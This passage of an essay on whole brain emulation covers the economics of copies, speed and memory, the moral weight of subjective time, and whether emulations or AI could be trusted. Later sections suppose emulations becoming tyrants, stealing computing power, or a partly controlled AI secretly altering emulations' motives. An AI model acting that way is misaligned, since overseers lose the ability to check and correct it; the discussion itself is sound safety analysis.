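Replacing tired emulations with rested copies, as Shulman suggests, would save money. Hanson expects such copies to work for about a subjective hour in many cases, and to cost a half or a third as much as ordinary workers. This is plausible because an ordinary emulation also needs hardware while it rests and sleeps. If it works 12 hours a day, it needs hardware for twice as many hours as it works, and if it works eight, for three times as many. Whatever a copy learned would be lost when it ended, but that could be an advantage in confidential work. For example, a copy could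 read private records, report only whether it had found a crime, and then end.

An operator could also rerun a failed attempt from the same starting point. Suppose an emulation solves 10% of the problems it tries. If it has a 10% chance on every problem, 20 independent attempts at each would solve about 88% of them. But if it always solves the same tenth of the problems and never the rest, 20 attempts would still solve only 10%. Retrying helps when an attempt failed through bad luck rather than lack of ability, and only if someone can recognise a correct answer. The restored emulation would not remember why the last attempt failed unless somebody left it a note. Restoring it also would not undo the attempt's effects on anyone else, such as a client it had offended.

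Saved states would also protect an emulation from accidents. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save a copy at least every five subjective minutes, which at a speed factor of 1,000 means every 0.3 seconds of real time. At $15 a terabyte, the disks for one full copy would cost $45,000, so frequent saves would have to record only what had changed since the last one. More backups would also give thieves more to steal. Hanson expects most emulations to fear having their minds stolen, because a thief could torture or enslave a copy or extract its secrets.

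Pausing would solve the biologist's problem of waiting 27 years for her cells, since a paused emulation experiences no delay. An emulation could also run very slowly. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains how Hanson estimated the slowest speed worth paying for. Memory costs the same at any speed, so once it accounts for most of the cost, slowing down further saves little. From the relative prices of computing and memory, Hanson put that limit at about a ten-billionth of human speed, with a range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth. At the middle figure, a thousand years would pass in about three subjective seconds.

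### Why copies could not simply combine their memories

If two copies of an emulated lawyer spent a year apart, one learning Japanese and the other tax law, their operator couldn't simply combine them into one lawyer who knows both. Learning changes the strength of many synapses, and each synapse can contribute to many memories. A synapse with a strength of 1 at the time of copying might rise to 1.4 in one copy and fall to 0.7 in the other. Adding both changes to the original strength gives 1.1 and averaging the two final strengths gives 1.05, but neither result matches the strength in either copy. Some new synapses would also exist in only one copy.

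Combining two copies might be easier after a short separation, because fewer of their changes would overlap. If each copy had changed a random 1% of its synapses, only 1% of the synapses changed in one would also have changed in the other. If each had changed 30%, the overlap would be 30%. The real overlap would probably be larger, because copies of one person would tend to use the same cells for similar experiences.

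Artificial networks give some reason to hope that the memories of separate emulations could be combined. In 2022 Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues trained copies of a network on different tasks, added together the changes that training had made, and obtained a network that could do several of the tasks. But nobody has combined the memories of two animals. A brain's learning rules also adjust its cells in response to their own activity, so a combined brain might not stay as its makers had set it.

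Sotala considers connecting minds directly and sharing self-contained modules for particular skills. He says modules would work only to the extent that skills can be separated from the rest of the mind. It isn't clear, for example, that a lawyer's knowledge of Japanese could be separated from her English, her hearing and her memories of Tokyo. Hanson suggests that emulations could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. This should work best between recent copies, which have the least to tell each other. Copies that had been apart for years would mostly have to teach each other as people do.

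### Living fast among slow people

Someone talking at 150 words a minute says a word every 0.4 seconds. To an emulation at a speed factor of 1,000, each word would seem to take 6 minutes and 40 seconds. A network delay of 0.1 seconds would feel like 100 seconds, so two such emulations on different continents could exchange messages but couldn't hold a normal conversation. Hanson calculates that emulations at this speed could meet comfortably in virtual reality only if they were within 15 kilometres of each other. If people can tolerate a delay of about 0.1 seconds, these emulations could tolerate about 0.1 milliseconds, in which light travels 15 kilometres and back. Over optical fibre, the limit would be about 10 kilometres.

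Physical work would also be awkward, because a human-sized robot arm would seem to move a thousand times too slowly. Hanson thinks a natural body for such an emulation would be about a millimetre tall, but he expects most of them to work in virtual offices.

An emulation that inherited a normal need for company would have to live among others running at a similar speed. Running one alone at 1,000 times human speed for a calendar week would mean 19 years of solitude for it. Hanson predicts that emulations would gather at a few standard speeds, each about eight times as fast as the one below it, and that cities might divide into regions by speed. A slower emulation could rent faster hardware for a meeting, but friends at adjacent standard speeds would still grow apart, since one would live about eight years for every year the other lived.

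Hanson expects these groups to become social classes, with faster emulations having higher status. Rulers could strengthen their control by running faster than their subjects. He doubts that one vote per emulation would work and considers weighting votes by speed, although this would require intrusive monitoring of everyone's speed.

Speed would also affect how much an emulation gained by saving. Hanson estimates that the emulation economy would double every few weeks. If it doubled every three weeks, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 57 subjective years per doubling, so the economy would seem to grow by about 1.2% per subjective year. An emulation with its source's present bias would have little reason to save at that rate, while an equally impatient one running at human speed could double its savings in three weeks. *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?*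 predicts that long lifespans would make emulations' wealth more unequal, and differences in speed could widen the gap.

### How to count fast hours and short lives

If emulations are conscious, their speed raises the moral question of whether to measure their experiences in calendar time or subjective time. Bostrom and Yudkowsky formulated, without arguing for it, the principle that subjective time counts where the length of an experience matters in itself. They asked what should happen to an emulation sentenced to four years in prison. At 1,000 times human speed, four calendar years would be 4,000 subjective years, while four subjective years would take about a day and a half.

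*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) also treats subjective time as the right measure of how much someone gains from a longer life. Paying for faster hardware would then give an emulation more life per calendar year, so it could benefit far more from extra money than people usually do. This gain matters even to those who care only about improving the lives of people who already exist, because it goes to an existing emulation and not to new copies. Measuring by subjective time also makes suffering more urgent, since a ten-minute delay in helping an emulation in pain would mean about another week of pain if it were running at 1,000 times human speed.

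*Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen 2025) argues that nobody has explained what felt duration is in a way that would make it matter. Merely believing that time has passed slowly isn't enough, since six minutes of pain are no better for someone who thinks they were five. One theory is that time feels slow when a person's thoughts run unusually fast compared with events around them. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. Mogensen finds this theory plausible, but sees no reason why faster thoughts should in themselves make a pain worse.

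Another theory is that experience consists of separate frames, like a film, and that more frames make an event feel longer. In support, Mogensen points out that a spinning disc can appear to turn backwards even in steady light, as wheels do on film. He can see why extra frames would make a pain worse if people were briefly unconscious between frames, because more frames could leave less time without pain. But clock time would still matter on this view, and the effect would have a limit. If each frame lasted 40 milliseconds and each gap 10, filling all the gaps would make the pain only 1.25 times as bad.

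A thought experiment that Mogensen describes convinces many people that suffering should be measured in subjective time. Tiny probes record all of a woman's brain activity throughout her life, and a computer later replays it, once in under an hour and once over decades. Both replays contain the same experiences, so it seems that neither could contain more suffering than the other. Mogensen replies that two experiences can match at every moment and still differ in value. A constant pain that lasts two seconds is surely worse than one that lasts one second, although each moment t of the shorter pain exactly matches moment 2t of the longer one.

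This example is less convincing when applied to emulations. Two seconds of pain in a human brain involve about twice as much neural activity as one second, whereas a slow replay involves exactly the same activity as a fast one. A reader made a related point in reply to Mogensen's own summary, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*. Lowering a processor's clock speed only lengthens the pauses between its steps, and the reader argued that such pauses matter no more than a period of unconsciousness. Mogensen could answer that the steps alone leave out something essential, because conscious experience takes place in time and abstract models of computation don't specify how long each step takes.

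Measuring pain by clock time also has strange implications. If an operator slowed an emulation to a thousandth of human speed during a one-hour headache, the headache would last nearly six weeks. By clock time it would be a thousand times worse, although the emulation would make the same complaints and remember only an hour of pain. By the same measure, a laboratory could make a painful experiment on an emulated mouse almost harmless by running the emulation faster.

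In his summary, Mogensen gives a 10–30% chance that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally, compared with the 70% that the researcher Jason Schukraft had given. Evidence for such differences comes partly from flickering lights, which look steady to people at about 60 flashes a second but to the pied flycatcher, a bird, only at 146. Emulations could differ from people by far more than that, so even a small chance that subjective time matters would greatly increase how much an hour of their experience counts on average. With a 10% chance, an hour at a speed factor of 1,000 would count as 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1, or about 101 hours. With a chance of one in a thousand, it would still count as about two. Both results assume that an ordinary human hour has the same value whether or not subjective time matters.

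Shulman and Bostrom point out that a copy that exists for only an hour would have an adult mind and could go on living for a long time if someone paid for its hardware. If dying young is a serious loss when a long life was possible, the copy could have an especially strong claim to more time. They say it may be unclear whether each copy counts as a new person. If it does, a firm that used a thousand one-hour copies a day would end 365,000 lives a year.

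## Whether inherited human motives would make emulations trustworthy

A firm that ran a thousand copies of one lawyer would want to know whether it could trust them. If fast copies did most of a country's work, everyone else would want to know too. People who worry about advanced AI ask the same question about the systems that engineers design, and some hope emulations would be safer because they would start with human motives.

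The hope that inherited human motives would make emulations trustworthy depends on three separate claims: that an emulation's motives would be human, that human motives are good, and that these motives would stay the same when the emulation gained powers no person has ever had. An accurate emulation of a murderer would have human motives but not good ones. An emulation of a kind woman might start out kind and become a tyrant after ruling others for several subjective decades.

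### Values that nobody has to write down

Anyone who designs a powerful AI has to give it goals, and a slightly wrong goal could do great harm if the AI pursues it very capably. Salamon and Shulman's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the thinking people can) argues that possible goals vary even more than the values of different animals do, and that most ways of changing the world on a large scale would kill us. Nobody has to write down goals for an emulation, because it inherits the values of the person whose brain was copied. It should also be easier to predict than a newly designed mind, which has no track record. If a woman has handled other people's money honestly for thirty years, that is evidence about how her emulation would behave.

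*Digital people could make AI safer* concludes that people could trust emulations as much as they trust any humans. It proposes using them to supervise other AI systems, because they could answer questions more cheaply than biological people. They would not be cheaper at first if a subjective hour cost $24,000 or more.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes augmentation, a method that starts with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and makes it more intelligent. Engineers can't do this with an AI they design from scratch, but they could try it with an emulation. For example, they could double its speed, give it and a saved copy of its earlier self the same moral dilemmas, and enhance it further only if their answers agreed. Bostrom warns that enhancement might corrupt the emulation's motives.

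Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) also think gradual change would be safer. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, they conclude that emulation would probably be less dangerous if it came sooner, because computers would be slower then and its effects on the world less sudden.

Salamon and Shulman hope that emulations could use their speed to make AI safer. They say the United States was four years ahead of its nearest rival in building a nuclear bomb. If a country with that lead ran emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed, the researchers would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures. At five times human speed, the limit given in the LessWrong memo, they would have 20 years. At either speed, they would have to wait for ordinary computers to run their experiments. Safety measures would still be needed because emulated researchers could also design a dangerous AI faster than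 people can.

### Whether the motives would be human

An emulation could inherit its source's knowledge without all of her motives. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that the cortex learns in much the same way throughout, while innate drives depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons elsewhere, each with its own job, such as keeping track of loneliness. Researchers carefully describe about ten more each year, so 3,000 would take 300 years. If the commenter is right, a modeller could model the cortex correctly but get a few of these groups wrong, producing a mind as clever as its source but less compassionate.

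*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* says it is "quite possible" that uploading someone would produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane", though the drug studies mostly found milder changes. A drunk person still has human motives, so an emulation could inherit human motives and still be unsafe.

Modellers who don't know how some part of the brain works could train an artificial network to do its job, much as Macke's team trained its model of the fly's visual system. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that this would weaken the reason for trusting the emulation. Training rewards a network for performing well, and many networks could do that without working the way the human part does. The post describes a hypothetical emulation that is just like a human for 30 seconds but gradually becomes more alien as its artificial learning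 rules take effect.

Another commenter on the post regards testing as emulation's main advantage. Ordinary people could compare an emulated mouse with living mice, then move on to primates, and could tell at each stage whether they were making progress. Researchers have no equally clear test of whether an AI's goals are safe. Being able to test emulations this way is a good reason to expect steady progress on fear, hunger and parental care, which mice also have, but tests on mice couldn't show whether a person's emulation would still keep a promise after forty subjective years.

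### Whether the motives would be good

Human motives include ambition and cruelty as well as kindness. One critic argues that even a perfectly accurate emulation could be dangerous, because societies with great inequalities of power have rarely treated their weaker members well, and enhanced emulations would be much more powerful than everyone else.

Economists study how people use power over a stranger with the dictator game. One player receives some money and decides how much, if any, to give to another player, who has no say. Christoph Engel pooled the results of more than a hundred papers in 2011 and found that people gave away 28% on average and 36% gave nothing. In 2007 John List changed the game so that players could also take a dollar from the other person, and the share who gave anything fell from 71% to 35%. His groups were small, but the result suggests that generosity depends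 partly on which options people have. An emulation would have many options that the person it was copied from never had.

Choosing carefully whom to scan would help make emulations trustworthy. A 2021 review by Ana Sanz-García and colleagues estimated that 1.2% of adults are psychopaths by the strictest common measure. Screening should exclude most of them, but the chance to become a million powerful copies might attract unusually ambitious volunteers, and those who scan brains for profit may care more about productivity than kindness.

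Asking volunteers about their own morals would be a poor way to screen them, because people deceive themselves. In a 2014 study by Constantine Sedikides and colleagues, prisoners in England rated themselves as kinder, more honest and more trustworthy than the average member of the community, and about as law-abiding. An emulation would inherit this habit, so it could sincerely promise to use its power well and then fail to do so.

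Human motives might still be better than those of a designed AI. The post that opposes emulation research calls an accurate human emulation a "mostly-aligned" general intelligence, meaning that its goals would mostly fit with what people want. The post's writer expects designed AI to wipe out humanity by default, and so thinks the risks of a true emulation would probably be worth taking. Someone who expects designed AI to be fairly safe has much less reason to take those risks.

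### Whether the motives would survive new powers

Nobody has had the power that many fast copies would have, so the evidence on how people use power comes from people with much less of it. The most famous study is weak evidence. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo had students play guards and prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University, and stopped after six days because some guards had become abusive. In 2019 Thibault Le Texier used the study's archives to show that the experimenters had coached the guards on how to treat the prisoners. When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a similar study with the BBC, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

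Many later experiments made people feel powerful by asking them to write about a time when they had power over someone. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that the exercise made people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. But Many Labs 3, a 2016 project that repeated ten psychology experiments at about 20 universities, included one of theirs and found no such effect.

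Experiments with real power over money are more informative. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders decide how much to pay themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers, or with more freedom to choose the payments, more often enriched themselves at the group's expense. Leaders who scored high on honesty were less corrupt at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. The sums were small and no leader had more than a few followers, so the study can't show how large the effect would be for a leader with a million followers.

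Behaviour can also change when motives don't. Brazil's federal government audited the accounts of towns chosen by lottery. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan reported in 2011 that mayors who could stand for re-election misappropriated 27% less than mayors who couldn't. Both groups may have been equally greedy, but voters could still punish the mayors who could run again. A person who has behaved well for thirty years has usually done so among employers, neighbours and courts that could punish her. Her record is therefore weaker evidence of how an emulation of her would behave if none of them could restrain it.

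An emulation could do more if it could steal computing power. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their property rights over computer time, and more likely to destabilise relations between countries if hackers could easily steal that time. An ambitious emulation that had to pay for its hardware could run only as many copies as it could afford. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research and open-source software, but they say openness could make emulation more dangerous if computers can't be made secure.

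Making an emulation more intelligent would mean changing the modelled brain, not just its circumstances. Salamon and Shulman warn that edited brains could "become inhuman fast", and the memo argues that making someone much smarter is a far larger change than the chemical changes that already alter personality. According to the memo, the effects would probably also be harder to interpret than those of changes to an AI whose structure engineers had chosen.

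Raising an emulation's intelligence in small steps would reduce the risk but could hide a slow change in its values. Suppose each step changed its answers to 1% of moral dilemmas, too few for a test to notice. If the changes never cancelled out, fifty steps would change about 40% of its answers, even though each version agreed with the previous one on 99% of dilemmas. Operators should therefore also compare every version with the original emulation. This would work only for dilemmas the original could understand, and a much more intelligent mind would face others.

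### Comparison with language models

According to the memo, an emulation would probably not be easier to trust than a language model, an AI system trained mainly on text. It argues that people can see much more of what happens inside language models, and that by the time emulations exist, people will have put far more work into designing and testing AI systems. It adds that even a perfect emulation might not stay trustworthy in the "extremely unusual circumstances" it would face.

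An operator could record the activity of every modelled neuron in an emulation, just as engineers can record every internal signal in a language model, which weakens the argument that language models are easier to see inside. A commenter on the post about harmful research points out that even with all these signals, nobody has a theory of how language models think. Any advantage of language models would therefore come from better tools and more practice at interpreting the signals. Researchers could develop similar tools for emulations, but probably not before the first emulations were running.

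The memo also rejects the idea of studying an emulation as a working example of human values. It says language models have already learned a great deal about those values from human writing, and that researchers can interview people without destroying their brains. One emulation might also be unrepresentative, and scanning more people would destroy more brains. These are good objections if the aim is to learn what people value, but a con artist can know what people value without caring about it. An accurate emulation of a kind person would care, for the same reasons that person does.

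### Brain-like AI as a by-product

Research on emulation could produce dangerous AI before it produces an emulation. The post that opposes such research argues that solving everything would be great, but solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would be "quite bad". While working towards a human emulation, researchers would learn to reproduce parts of what makes brains intelligent. AI companies could combine those parts with ordinary machine learning to build a capable system without any person's values. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, an AI that copied only a few key insights from the brain might be very unlike a human.

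A commenter favours emulating a mouse as a harmless first step. The post's writer replies that someone else could take the model, multiply its cortex many times and train the result. Scaling up a mouse's cortex might not produce much intelligence, but someone could do the same with a monkey or chimpanzee model, and the writer finds it hard to believe that all these models would be useless to AI companies.

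Supporters of emulation answer that copying a brain doesn't require understanding it. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that the neuroscientist Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg discussed the risk and concluded that emulation research would not necessarily reveal advances that help AI. Eckersley and Sandberg suggest, less firmly, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because more emulations would exist at the start. The post's writer doubts that researchers could limit themselves to copying, because they would have to test their models on small pieces of brain and fill gaps by training. The writer adds that anyone who could copy a whole brain could also copy a piece of cortex.

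Mapping a whole brain might help safety more than it helps AI companies. The commenter who described the innate drives argues that small laboratories have already studied the wiring of the cortex in great detail, so a whole-brain map would reveal little more about how the cortex learns. But it could speed up research on the drives, which AI companies don't need in order to build capable systems. The post's writer is only slightly persuaded.

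The historical record favours the supporters, but not decisively. The memo has an appendix, mostly written by Claude, that lists 20 major advances in deep learning, the method behind most current AI. By its count, neuroscience strongly influenced two of them, the more recent from 1989. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. The post's writer replies that AI has gained little from neuroscience because neuroscientists have not yet got very far, and that it would gain more if they came close to a real emulation.

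### Arriving after general AI

None of this would help with the first powerful AI systems if emulations arrived after them. The memo's writer expects general AI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. Max Schons, who wrote the Asimov Press essay, thinks the first human emulation could come in the late 2040s on optimistic assumptions, but allows for another 20 to 50 years. The neuroscientists who gave even odds of one by 2125 were less hopeful. The philosopher Bradford Saad (2025) describes progress on detailed human emulation as modest compared with deep learning. He once thought emulations might help make AI safe, but is now pessimistic, partly because he thinks they are very unlikely to arrive in time. *Digital people could make AI safer* also calls emulation a bad plan if general AI is close.

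General AI could speed up only some of the remaining work. Neurons grown for experiments take months to mature, and scanning takes time however clever the researchers are. The memo allows 3 to 12 months for finding the brain's update rules, 2 to 4 for testing them on a mouse and 2 to 4 for a human scan, a total of 7 to 20 months. Salamon and Shulman consider using a partly controlled AI to create emulations, which could then help build a better AI. But people would have to trust the first AI not to alter the emulations' motives, and they might not be able to check whether it had.

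The memo's best case for emulation is a world in which governments halt AI development and wait for emulations. It gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety and a 10% chance that politics would allow such a halt. It estimates that spending $100 million now would make emulations arrive about a third of a month sooner, which would cut the chance of the halt collapsing too early by 0.3 percentage points. If having emulations in time lowered the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster by 10 percentage points, the money would reduce that risk by about three in a million. All these numbers are guesses. Raising both of the 10% chances to 50% would increase the benefit to 75 in a million.
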